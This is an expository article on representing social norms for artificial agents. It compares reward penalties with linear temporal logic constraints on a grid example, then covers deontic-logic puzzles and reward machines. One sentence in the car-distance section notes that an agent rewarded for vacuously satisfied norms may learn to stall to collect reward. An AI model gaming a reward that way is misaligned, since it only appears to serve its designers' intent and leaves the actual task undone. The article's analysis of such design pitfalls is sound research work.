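# Reward-based and logic-based specification of social norms for artificial agents

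## Norms, uncertain environments and two ways to encode a rule

A robot or program that works among people needs some representation of their social rules, such as waiting your turn, paying before you leave and not interrupting someone who is on the phone. The two main ways to encode such a rule are as a numerical reward or penalty, which is added to the total the agent maximises, and as a logical formula that the agent's behaviour should make true. How to choose between them is a question in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into artificial agents. Most of the evidence comes from theorems and small simulations, and observations of robots in real households have not yet settled the question.

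### What makes a rule a norm

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025) describes norms as social rules about what members of a community may, must or must not do in different situations. Many of these rules are unwritten. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as summarised in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild*, a norm also requires that people prefer to follow it given certain expectations about what others do and what others think one should do. The computational literature mostly uses a simpler notion, in which a norm is a rule about what an agent ought, ought not or may do, often only under a condition. This notion leaves out the expectations that sustain a norm in a community.

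Even this thin notion of a norm differs from a physical constraint. The *Deontic Logic* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the principle that whatever is necessary is true. For example, if a wall makes it impossible to pass, nobody passes. But what is obligatory does not always happen. A robot that ought to stay out of a room may go in anyway, and the rule still applies afterward.

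A norm also differs from a goal, which an agent is finished with once it has achieved it. A norm may require nothing most of the time, because its condition is false, and then suddenly bind an agent that is busy with something else. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) points out that some norms work like taboos, which simply must not be broken, while others are closer to aspirations. People can be kind to children to a greater or lesser degree, for example. Norms can also conflict. Opening a fire hydrant to cool the neighbourhood's children in a heat wave may break the water restrictions of a drought.

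People also cite norms when they blame one another and when they defend themselves. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that an agent must refer to norms explicitly when it responds to blame, so it must represent them in a form that can be inspected and put into words. This requirement favours logic, because a formula is easier to translate into a sentence than a table of numbers. It is a premise about what agents in social roles need, though, not an experimental finding.

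### A grid with one forbidden cell

Arnold and colleagues use a small example in which an agent moves around a three-by-three grid. The upper-left and upper-right cells are goals, and reaching either one ends the episode. Entering the upper-left cell is for some reason immoral, although it is easier to reach than the other goal and may give a higher reward.

This example uses invented numbers so that results can be calculated. A robot starts in the lower-left cell and can try to move north, south, east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was; a move into the outer wall does nothing. The robot receives a reward of 10 for entering the upper-left cell, 8 for entering the upper-right cell and 0 for everything else.

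This is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the nine cells), a set of actions (the four moves), and a transition probability P(s, a, s′) of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The name refers to the Markov property, which holds when the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, but other policies may depend on the whole history.

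The payments are a Markov reward, a function R(s, a, s′) of the latest transition alone. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise the discounted return

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that shrinks each reward according to how late it comes. Because moves can fail, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. With γ = 0.9, heading straight north to the upper-left cell takes two successful moves and has an expected return of about 8.8. The upper-right cell takes four, and the return falls to about 5.6. An agent with no norm goes north.

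The designer needs a vocabulary to state the norm. A labelled MDP adds one by recording which basic propositions are true in each state. Two propositions are enough here: u, which is true only in the upper-left cell, and r, which is true only in the upper-right cell.

### The rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators for time to propositional logic, which has "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of states, so a robot that reaches a goal cell is treated as staying there forever and collecting nothing more.

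| Operator | Reading | In the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | φ at the next time step | Xu: after one more step the robot is in the upper-left cell |
| Gφ | φ now and at all future time steps | G¬u: the robot is never in the upper-left cell |
| Fφ | φ now or at some future time step | Fr: the robot is in the upper-right cell sooner or later |
| φ U ψ | ψ eventually, and φ until then | ¬u U r: the robot reaches the upper-right cell and keeps out of the upper-left until it does |

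The norm in the grid is G¬u, which means that u must never hold. Conditional norms usually have the form G(C → D), which means that whenever condition C holds, duty D must hold too. D may itself contain temporal operators. The grid norm fits this form, with C trivially true and ¬u as the duty.

The formula G¬u is true of runs in which the robot never enters the upper-left cell and false of runs in which it does. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave out any symbol for "ought" and treat every formula on the agent's list as obligatory. The formula is therefore a norm only because of how the planner uses it, which will matter once agents start breaking rules.

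To use the formula, a planner needs to know at each step how things stand with it. It gets this from an automaton, a small machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of each cell as the robot arrives. For G¬u two automaton states suffice. Call them *clean* and *broken*:

- The automaton starts in *clean* and stays there as long as u is false.
- When it reads u, it moves to *broken*.
- From *broken* there is no way back.

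A run satisfies the norm exactly when the automaton stays in *clean* forever. Formulas in general need more complex automata. Kasenberg and Scheutz use deterministic Rabin automata, which accept or reject an infinite run according to which automaton states it visits infinitely often and which only finitely often. Software can build one from any LTL formula.

The planner then combines the automaton with the grid. Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair (s, q) of a cell and an automaton state. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the original probability P(s, a, s′) if reading the labels of s′ takes the automaton from q to q′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The robot starts in (lower-left, *clean*). Nine cells and two automaton states make eighteen pairs, but the robot can only be in nine of them, the upper-left cell paired with *broken* and the other eight cells paired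 with *clean*. These nine pairs reproduce the original grid, so for this norm the planner needs to know only the current cell.

Other norms need the product MDP's extra states because they depend on the robot's history. For example, suppose the robot must pass through the centre cell before it enters the upper-right cell. From the middle-right cell, it may go north if it came through the centre, but not if it came up the right-hand column. The product MDP represents these cases as two separate states for the same cell.

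### The same rule as a penalty and as a constraint

To encode the norm in the reward, the designer subtracts a penalty c whenever the robot enters the upper-left cell. The new reward is still Markov, since whether the penalty applies depends only on the current transition. The forbidden route is now worth about 0.88 × (10 − c), compared with 5.6 for the permitted one, so the robot goes to the upper-right cell if c is above roughly 3.7.

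When the norm is a constraint, it removes options before any reward is counted. Arnold and colleagues describe an agent that maximises reward over only those state-action pairs that maximally satisfy the norms. The robot has 28 state-action pairs in total, four moves in each of the seven cells that are not goals. G¬u rules out two of them: going north from the middle-left cell and going west from the top-middle cell. Every policy built from the other 26 is certain to keep the norm, including one that bumps into the south wall forever. Maximising reward over these policies gives the four-move route to the upper-right. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, applies the same general approach to whole ethical theories, with the agent optimising its task while it follows an ethical framework.

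Both encodings produce the same behaviour here because the rule needs no memory and conflicts with nothing else the robot ought to do. They differ when the rewards change. If somebody raises the reward in the upper-left cell from 10 to 20, the penalty has to rise above 13.7 or the robot will break the rule, and whoever changed the reward may not know that. The constraint needs no adjustment. However, no reward can outweigh it, so the robot would not enter the cell even for a reward of a million, and for some rules people would want it to make an exception long before that.

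Chance also complicates the constraint. In the grid, a failed move leaves the robot in place, which is harmless. If a failed move could instead push the robot one cell north, no action in the middle-left cell would guarantee that it keeps the norm. Planners for LTL in MDPs therefore usually maximize the probability of satisfying the formula and use reward to choose between policies that tie.

### Where the argument came from

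Early machine ethics relied on logic. In 2005 and 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed writing a robot's ethical code in a deontic logic, which represents obligation, prohibition and permission, and having the robot reason from it. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, objected that such systems need all their ethical rules in advance. Such an agent cannot set out to learn what is right, and it has no way to decide well while it is still unsure.

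Their alternative was to treat ethics as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience how to maximise reward. They assume there is one true ethical utility function and make it part of the hidden state of a *partially observable* MDP, so the agent gets only clues about it. One of their two test cases is a deliberately silly dilemma borrowed from Stuart Armstrong, in which the agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is. Baking is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and choosing the wrong act is worth 0. Without asking which is ethical, the agent can expect 0.5 from baking and 1.5 from killing. Asking first and then acting on the answer has an expected value of 2, so the best policy is to ask.

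The example neatly shows that the mathematics can give an agent a reason to find out what is right before acting. But asking carries no penalty here, and the answer is always correct. The designer also had to list the candidate utility functions in advance, which somewhat weakens the complaint that rule-based systems need everything specified beforehand.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) doubted that anyone could write values down explicitly for agents that act across many domains. They thought that even a literal translation of a whole body of law into a utility function was far beyond what anyone could do, and that it would work badly because law relies on people to interpret it case by case. This objection applies as much to handwritten formulas as to handwritten rewards. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning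 (IRL) as one possible solution, in which the system watches how people behave and infers the reward function they seem to be maximising. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built on this idea to define value alignment formally as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not at first know what that reward is.

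Arnold and colleagues at Tufts University responded to the IRL proposal in 2017. They argued that ethical judgement involves intentions, reasons, norms and what the agent would have done otherwise, and that a reward function inferred from behaviour makes none of these available for questioning or correction. In 2018 Kasenberg and Scheutz, also at Tufts, criticised both logic-based and reward-based approaches. They argued that logical systems had to guard against normative explosion, where one conflict makes everything obligatory, and mostly assumed a world without chance, while reward-based agents had no explicit norms to consult when two of them conflicted. They proposed a planner that puts LTL norms into an MDP and, when it cannot satisfy them all, suspends some with a penalty. In the same year Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz compared IRL with a method that infers logical formulas from behaviour.

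These three papers share authors and a laboratory, which was building the alternative it recommended, so they are better read as one argument than as independent confirmation. They do not reject reinforcement learning. The robot in the grid still learns from reward, but Arnold and colleagues argue that reward alone is not enough.

In a literature review, Vishwanath (2024) noted a trend towards reinforcement learning in machine ethics. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place existing methods on a continuum from fully handwritten rules to fully learned behaviour, find most of them near the two ends, and argue for methods in between.

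The forbidden cell is too simple an example to decide between the two encodings. With harder norms, they can be compared by which rules they let a designer express, what the agent does when it cannot follow all its rules, and how much computation they require.

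## Conflicts, exceptions and broken obligations in deontic logic

Logicians studied norms more complex than a forbidden cell long before anyone tried to build norms into robots. Deontic logic adds an operator O to propositional logic, so that Op means "p is obligatory". The best-known system, standard deontic logic, defines p as permitted (Pp) when ¬p is not obligatory, and as forbidden (Fp) when ¬p is obligatory. The usual interpretation uses a set of acceptable worlds, in which everyone does what they should. Op is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and the system assumes there is at least one such world.

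That assumption causes a problem when someone has two duties but can carry out only one, because there is no possible world in which both are fulfilled.

### What counts as a conflict

The philosopher Lou Goble began *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) from this mismatch: conflicts between norms look commonplace, yet standard deontic logic makes them impossible. Kasenberg and Scheutz take their definition of a norm conflict from Goble's paper. Two things φ and ψ conflict when

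Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

where ◇ means "it is possible that". In other words, each is obligatory and they are not possible together. Goble gives an example in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), which Gabbay, Horty and colleagues edited. Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon, and her committee has an important meeting at the same time.

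Goble lets ◇ stand for whatever kind of possibility suits the case, including what the agent is able to do. So a robot with enough charge to clean only one of two rooms may face a conflict that it would not face with a full battery. Conflicts can also involve more than two norms. If the robot must clean three rooms by noon but has time for only two, whichever two they are, every pair of duties is compatible but the three together are not. Software that compares norms two at a time will miss this conflict.

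Obligations can conflict even when the choice between them is easy. If Ada's son is afraid of the circus, she should probably go to the meeting, but she still made the promise.

### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Let c mean that Ada is at the circus and m that she is at the meeting. Let b be any statement, such as "Ada robs a bank". The symbol □ means "it is necessary that".

| Step | Formula | Reason |
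|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oc | Ada promised her son |
| 2 | Om | The committee needs her |
| 3 | ¬◇(c ∧ m) | She cannot be in both places |
| 4 | O(c ∧ m) | Aggregation: if two things are each obligatory, doing both is obligatory |
| 5 | □((c ∧ m) → b) | In classical logic, something impossible implies everything |
| 6 | Ob | Closure under necessary consequence: whatever an obligatory thing necessitates is obligatory too |

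This is normative explosion. The argument works for any b, so Ada ought to rob the bank, and she also ought not to.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" is usually written Op → ◇p. Applied to step 4 of the table, it gives ◇(c ∧ m), which contradicts step 3, so the conflict becomes a logical contradiction and not just a source of absurd duties. In 1962 E. J. Lemmon proposed giving up the principle to allow for conflicts, but steps 1 to 6 do not use it, so everything still becomes obligatory.

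Standard deontic logic also produces a contradiction through its axiom Op → ¬O¬p, which means that nobody ought both to do something and not to do it. Being at the circus rules out being at the meeting, so Oc implies O¬m by closure, and Om implies ¬O¬m by the axiom. A logic that tolerates conflicts therefore has to block both this argument and the one in the table.

### Weakening the logic

One remedy is to give up aggregation, as Bernard Williams suggested in 1965 and Ruth Barcan Marcus again in 1980. Ada then has two duties but no duty to do both, and the argument stops at step 3. An example that John Horty used against such logics shows the drawback. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight in the army. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service, but without aggregation the logic can't combine the two premises to reach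 that conclusion.

An obvious compromise is to combine obligations only when they are jointly possible. Smith's case then comes out right, but Goble's handbook chapter shows that explosion returns in a slightly milder form:

1. Om gives O¬c, because Ada cannot be at the circus if she is at the meeting.
2. Closure weakens Oc to O(c ∨ b) and O¬c to O(¬c ∨ b).
3. If b is possible, these two obligations are compatible, so aggregation applies to them. Together they amount to Ob.

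Everything possible is now obligatory, including the bank robbery.

The two-phase logic of van der Torre and Tan blocks this argument by allowing compatible obligations to be combined in the first phase and the results to be weakened only in the second. Smith's duty to serve can still be derived, but b can no longer be introduced by weakening an obligation before combining it with another. The logic needs a different O operator for each phase, and Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, report that even its inventors find this intuitively strange. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, instead start from a logic of Goble's that lacks aggregation and add a context-dependent form of the principle.

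In 2009, Goble preferred to restrict closure. If p necessitates q, then Op yields Oq only when p is also permitted, meaning there is no obligation against it. In Goble's system, anything necessary is trivially obligatory, including the negation of the impossible c ∧ m, so c ∧ m is not permitted and step 6 fails.

But this restriction can block too much. Suppose Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, and also ought to refuse the taxes and volunteer with the homeless. These duties conflict only over the taxes. Most people would conclude that he should still register and volunteer, but Goble's restricted logic cannot derive both. Strasser and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that users have to add the permissions by hand. In a large set of norms, users may not notice that an obligation conflicts with another, and if they declare it permitted, they create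 a contradiction. Strasser and colleagues instead propose an adaptive logic, which treats obligations as free of conflict as far as the premises allow. When there are no conflicts, it gives exactly the same conclusions as standard deontic logic.

A more radical option is to reject step 5. In paraconsistent logics, which Graham Priest among others defends, a contradiction does not imply everything. But avoiding explosion also requires rejecting the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", the pattern of reasoning in Smith's case.

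In a 2009 paper, Goble presented a new logic as meeting all three of the paper's criteria of adequacy, but in 2013 Goble admitted to having been more optimistic about such logics in 2009. The evidence on all sides consists of proofs and a few invented arguments that seem valid to the people discussing them. Goble concedes that some of those arguments are controversial.

### Ranking the obligations

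None of these weaker logics determines where Ada ought to go. Another approach goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 distinguished *prima facie* obligations, which other obligations can outweigh, from what someone ought to do all things considered. Conflicts occur only among the *prima facie* obligations, and what Ada ought to do all things considered still obeys standard deontic logic.

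The hard part is working out what Ada ought to do overall when her obligations conflict. The traditional answer is that she ought to do whatever outweighs every competing obligation. Suppose the circus matters most to her, then the meeting, and then a phone call to her sister, which she could make from the circus but not from the meeting. The traditional answer drops the phone call because the meeting outweighs it, even though she is not going to the meeting. Goble's chapter describes a better procedure, which starts with the weightiest obligation and works down, keeping each one that is compatible with those already kept. If some obligations are tied or incomparable, the procedure is repeated for every way of breaking the ties, and only what follows every time is obligatory. When the circus and the meeting are tied, Ada ought to go to one or the other, but she is not obliged to go to either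 in particular.

Kasenberg and Scheutz state a simpler priority principle, which permits ¬φ if φ and ψ conflict and ψ is stronger. They say this blocks explosion. But on the usual definition, permitting ¬φ means φ is not obligatory, which contradicts the assumption that it is. The principle needs something like Ross's distinction to make sense, and their planner does separate the full set of obligations from a subset of "obeyable" ones. They add numerical weights for norms of equal rank.

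Programmers can also write a ranking directly into a program. In answer set programming, a programmer writes logical rules and a solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit them. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) write norms as constraints that the solver may break for a penalty. Each constraint has a level and a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn. In one test case, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. With the child at level 3 and the dinner at level 2, the solver returns one answer, in which she helps the child.

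The levels produce a lexicographic priority, so no number of kept dinner appointments could make up for neglecting the child. Where that is too strict, several norms can share a level, and three obligations of weight 1 then count as much as one of weight 3. Someone still has to supply the levels and weights, and the logic does not specify where they should come from.

### Exceptions and permissions

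Many apparent conflicts are really exceptions. Hatschka and colleagues discuss a well-known set of rules for holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The seaside rule is a permission that acts as an exception to the ban on fences, so a fence by the sea breaks no rule and can be any colour. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when someone has violated another obligation. An inland owner with a white fence has still broken the ban, though less badly than a neighbour with a green one. If the rules were rewritten as "a fence is allowed if it is white", the inland owner's white fence would no longer be a violation.

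Standard deontic logic cannot express these rules properly. A white fence is a fence, so an obligation to have a white fence implies an obligation to have a fence, which contradicts the ban on fences. The permission to have a fence, Pf, also contradicts the ban, O¬f, because Pf is equivalent to ¬O¬f.

Logicians therefore introduced conditional obligation, written O(p|q) and read "p is obligatory given q". On a common interpretation, O(p|q) is true when p holds in the best of the worlds where q holds. The best worlds overall have no fence, and the best worlds with a fence have a white one, so the ban and the colour rule no longer contradict each other. The seaside permission still needs a way to override the ban.

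In another chapter of the handbook edited by Gabbay and colleagues, Sven Ove Hansson argues that a set of norms should include explicit permissions. People may behave the same way in a town with no rule about notice boards as in a town that explicitly permits them to post their opinions on them. But if somebody proposes to ban anti-government notices, the explicit permission gives opponents of the ban a legal defence.

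Where an exception is written also affects what happens when the rules change. In one of Hansson's examples, a school requires four hours of schoolwork every day, and the head then makes an exception requiring pupils to spend Sundays outdoors. The school board could have achieved the same result by changing the schoolwork rule to "every day except Sunday" and adding a separate rule about going outdoors. If the board later scraps the outdoor requirement, Sunday schoolwork becomes required again if the exception was separate, but not if it was written into the schoolwork rule. A designer who builds every exception into one long formula may therefore get the right behaviour at first but the wrong behaviour after a rule changes.

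Hansson notes that legal systems usually leave conflicting norms in place and decide between them case by case, so a norm overridden in one case may still apply in another.

### Chisholm's puzzle

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause trouble even without exceptions. Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones who ought to go and help his neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives the four sentences of the story and their most natural translation, with g for going and t for telling the neighbours that he is coming:

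- Jones ought to go: Og.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t).
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O¬t.
- He does not go: ¬g.

Standard deontic logic derives Ot from Og and O(g → t), and propositional logic derives O¬t from ¬g and ¬g → O¬t. Although the story is an ordinary one, it therefore implies that Jones both ought to tell them and ought not to, which the axiom Op → ¬O¬p rules out.

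Two other translations remove the clash, but each makes one sentence redundant, whereas in the story every sentence adds something. If we write the duty to tell as g → Ot, it is true simply because Jones does not go, as any conditional starting with g would be. If we write the ban on telling as O(¬g → ¬t), it already follows from Og. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a general pattern in which many formal versions are either inconsistent or fail to keep the sentences independent.

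With conditional obligations, the story can be written as Og, O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g, which are consistent and independent. But we still need to derive what Jones ought to do now. If we can derive O¬t from O(¬t|¬g) because he is staying at home, and Ot from O(t|g) because he ought to go, the obligations conflict again. The logic therefore has to block one of these steps or keep the two results separate. Other solutions add time, so that Jones ought to go and say so while he can still go, and ought to say nothing once he cannot. This works for Jones but not for the fence example, because the fence and its colour are present at the same time.

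### The car that is too close

Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld give an example from driving in Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). A car must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more space ahead. Let b mean that the vehicle behind is too close, and s that the car slows down.

In propositional logic, → is the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose the designer writes the slowing-down rule as O(b → s). The distance rule gives O¬b, and ¬b implies both b → s and b → ¬s, so closure already yields both O(b → s) and O(b → ¬s). The designer's formula therefore adds nothing, and a designer who wrote O(b → ¬s) by mistake would get no warning.

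Writing b → Os instead does at least produce a duty to slow down when another driver gets too close. But on a clear road the formula is true only because b is false, and b → O¬s is true for the same reason. If the car also ought not to slow down when it has enough room, written O(¬b → ¬s), the example has the same form as Chisholm's, and the car both ought to slow down and ought not to.

Vacuous truth is also a practical problem. Ciabattoni and Neufeld point out that an agent rewarded whenever it satisfies a conditional norm also collects the reward when the norm does not apply, and may learn to stall for more reward. LTL uses the same material conditional, so G¬b implies G(b → s).

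Slowing down does not undo the original violation, either. The gap behind is still too small, even if the other driver caused it.

### A small defeasible theory

Defeasible deontic logic replaces the material conditional with a rule that may lose to another rule. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, describe norms in this tradition as having the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion". The arrow ⇒ means roughly "normally". Consider a household robot with two rules:

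- r₁: phone ⇒ O¬speak (if someone is on the phone, do not speak)
- r₂: smoke ⇒ Ospeak (if there is smoke, speak up)

A superiority relation, r₂ > r₁, makes the smoke rule the stronger one. The robot sees a person on the phone and smells smoke. To conclude that it ought to speak, it reasons as follows:

1. It looks for a rule that supports Ospeak and whose condition holds. There is smoke, so r₂ applies.
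2. It looks for applicable rules that support the opposite. Someone is on the phone, so r₁ applies too.
3. It checks whether a stronger applicable rule defeats each opponent. Since r₂ > r₁, it does.
4. It concludes Ospeak. It cannot conclude O¬speak, because r₁ does not defeat r₂.

The two obligations never appear together as conclusions, so they cannot be combined to derive that everything is obligatory. If there is no smoke, r₂ does not apply and the robot ought to keep quiet. If there is smoke but no superiority relation, each rule blocks the other and the robot derives neither obligation. It is less clear whether the robot should then conclude that speaking is permitted. Governatori and Mullins examine the question of deriving permissions from conflicting norms for legal reasoning.

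An exception works the same way. Suppose the person on the phone has told the robot that it may interrupt. A third rule, invited ⇒ Pspeak, is stronger than r₁, so it lifts the ban without creating a duty to speak.

The car needs two rules and no superiority relation. One rule is unconditional and gives O¬b, the duty to keep the distance, and the other is b ⇒ Os. When the vehicle behind is too close, the car can conclude both O¬b and Os, and comparing O¬b with the fact b shows that it has broken the distance rule. On a clear road, b ⇒ Os yields nothing. Jones's story can also be handled this way if only facts can trigger rules. He ought to go, and since he is not going, he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is. However, the logic can then no longer derive "Jones ought to tell them" from "Jones ought to go" while his decision is still open.

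Conclusions in defeasible deontic logic are also less stable, since a new fact can overturn them. However, Hatschka and colleagues describe it as an exception among deontic logics, most of which have neither defeasible rules nor efficient provers.

### What an encoding has to do

These cases lead to five requirements for any encoding of norms, whether it uses formulas or rewards:

- It must contain a conflict. Ada's double booking should have no effect on whether she ought to pay her rent, and Roberts's dispute over taxes should not cancel his duty to register.
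- It must choose within the conflict, including when the norms are tied or nobody has ranked them.
- It must rank violations. A tailgated car that slows down does better than one that does not, so a simple verdict of "violated" is too coarse.
- It must handle exceptions. A fence by the sea should count as no violation at all, and it should be possible to withdraw the exception later without rewriting the ban.
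- It must identify which norm the agent broke. The answer-set program of Hatschka and colleagues has difficulty here, because it rules out any answer in which the agent fails to do something marked as obligatory. A norm that the agent breaks therefore shows up as a penalty, not as an obligation that still holds.

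## Which norms a reward function can express

A penalty could encode the rule against entering the grid's forbidden cell because a single move breaks it. Many norms depend on what happened earlier, and a Markov reward can reflect the past only if the current state records it.

Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shop in which the state records whether the agent is holding a trinket and whether it has paid. A penalty for leaving with an unpaid trinket captures the norm against shoplifting. If the state recorded only what the agent is holding, the reward function could not distinguish a thief from a paying customer, and the designer would have to penalise both or neither.

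### Why a Markov reward cannot depend on the past

In a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, at least one policy that maximises the expected return is stationary and deterministic, so it always picks the same action in a given state. Arnold and colleagues cite Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes for the proof. Because transitions and rewards are Markov, the best return the agent can expect from a state is the same on every visit. An action that is best on one visit is therefore best on every visit, and the agent can always choose it without lowering its expected return.

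No Markov reward on a given set of states can make an agent prefer to keep a norm that requires different actions on different visits to the same state. If keeping the norm maximises the reward, both actions must be equally good in that state, so an agent that always picks the same one also maximises the reward. The designer can at most make the agent indifferent between keeping the norm and breaking it, for example by setting every reward to zero.

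### A robot that forgets where it came from

Arnold and colleagues built a small deterministic example with two norms:

- If p holds, q must hold at the next step and r at the step after that: G(p → X(q ∧ Xr)).
- If s holds, q must hold at the next step and r must not hold at the step after that: G(s → X(q ∧ X¬r)).

The environment has three states, and the sequence of correct actions in the paper implies these transitions:

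| State | What is true there | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | p | a₀ | s₁ |
| s₁ | q | a₁ | s₂ |
| s₁ | q | a₂ | s₀ |
| s₂ | r and s | a₀ | s₁ |

The paper gives no story for the example, but it could involve a robot waiter moving between a kitchen (s₀), a corridor (s₁) and a dining room (s₂). A waiter that enters the corridor from the kitchen must go on to the dining room, and one that enters from the dining room must not turn back, so it has to go to the kitchen. The correct actions are a₀, a₁, a₀, a₂, repeated in that order. In the corridor, the correct action alternates between a₁ and a₂, even though the state is s₁ each time.

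Arnold and colleagues state that any fixed choice in the corridor breaks the norms 50 percent of the time, and that a policy that chooses at random also fails half the time on average. A fixed choice does agree with the correct sequence on half the visits. However, the robot's choice also determines which room it will come from next, and following the transitions through gives different figures, which do not appear in the paper:

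- A robot that always chooses a₁ gets from the kitchen to the dining room correctly once. After that it shuttles between the corridor and the dining room and breaks the second norm on every visit to the corridor.
- A robot that always chooses a₂ returns to the kitchen each time and breaks the first norm on every visit.
- Suppose the robot chooses a₁ with probability x. In the long run it arrives from the dining room with probability x and from the kitchen with probability 1 − x, because its previous choice decided which. It succeeds if it came from the kitchen and chooses a₁, or came from the dining room and chooses a₂. The success rate is (1 − x)x + x(1 − x) = 2x(1 − x).

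This rate is at most one half, which the robot reaches only by tossing a fair coin. At x = 0.9, the rate is 0.18. So the paper is right that no stationary policy keeps these norms, but deterministic policies do much worse than it claims.

### Adding the history to the state

A reward function can express both norms if the state records which room the robot came from. The corridor then becomes two states, "corridor, from the kitchen" and "corridor, from the dining room", with a reward of 1 for the correct turn in each. This reward is Markov on the new set of four states, and the robot can collect it on every visit only by keeping both norms.

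Arnold and colleagues anticipated the objection that states could include history. They replied that obeying all conceivable norms would require each state to contain the agent's whole history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from what it had learned. Storing only the morally relevant history requires a process that distinguishes states by that history, and they argued that this process would have to come from outside inverse reinforcement learning.

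Kasenberg and colleagues made the reply more precise in 2018, with a care robot that must remember whether a person has consented. They argued that anyone who relies on adding history to the state must assume at least one of these things:

- The designers foresee every fact about the past that will matter. Kasenberg and colleagues think this is almost certainly false in general social settings, and that knowing which facts will matter is virtually the same as knowing the norm.
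- The state stores everything that could matter. Before the agent starts running, the only safe bound on this is its entire history, which is too much to work with.
- Some mechanism adds the right memory when the agent learns a new norm. They accept that this would work, and point out that the automaton built from an LTL formula is such a mechanism.

The claim about foresight is too strong. A designer could have a café robot record who has paid without knowing whether customers should pay before or after they eat. The whole reply also concerns agents that must learn norms they haven't been given. A designer who already knows the norm can work out from it what the robot needs to remember, as with the waiter.

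Kasenberg and colleagues also concede that the mechanism does not have to use logic. A recurrent neural network could store the relevant history in its hidden states, although people would find the network harder to inspect.

### Reward machines

A reward machine adds the missing memory while still using rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it in *Reward Machines* as a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. At each step it receives the set of propositions that are currently true, moves to a new machine state and outputs a reward function. The simplest version outputs a number instead of a function.

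In one example of a reward machine, an office robot must collect coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state where the robot has no coffee and moves to a second state when the robot reaches the coffee. Arriving at the office in the second state gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward is Markov on pairs of a location and a machine state, but not on locations alone, because the reward for arriving at the office depends on whether the robot has already collected the coffee. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) has a visual version of the same problem, in which an image of a grid shows which item the agent is standing on but not which items it has already visited.

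The waiter needs a machine with only two states:

- In *from kitchen*, reaching the dining room earns 1 and switches the machine to *from dining room*. Returning to the kitchen earns 0 and changes nothing.
- In *from dining room*, reaching the kitchen earns 1 and switches the machine to *from kitchen*. Returning to the dining room earns 0 and changes nothing.

Entering the corridor gives a reward of 0 and does not change the machine's state. A stationary policy that depends on both the room and the machine state can now choose correctly between a₁ and a₂ every time.

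This construction is nearly the same as the product MDP from the LTL approach, but a reward machine assigns numerical rewards based on what its states track, whereas the automaton for a formula accepts or rejects the whole run. A designer can also start from a formula. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) attaches rewards to formulas of a temporal logic for finite sequences and compiles the result into a minimal equivalent MDP.

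A reward machine has finite memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it can distinguish between histories only if a finite set of regular expressions can describe the difference. It can express "stop after three warnings", because counting to three takes only a few states, but it cannot express a norm of repaying exactly as many favours as one has received if there is no limit on the number of favours. The automata that planners build from LTL formulas are also finite, so logic has no advantage in this respect.

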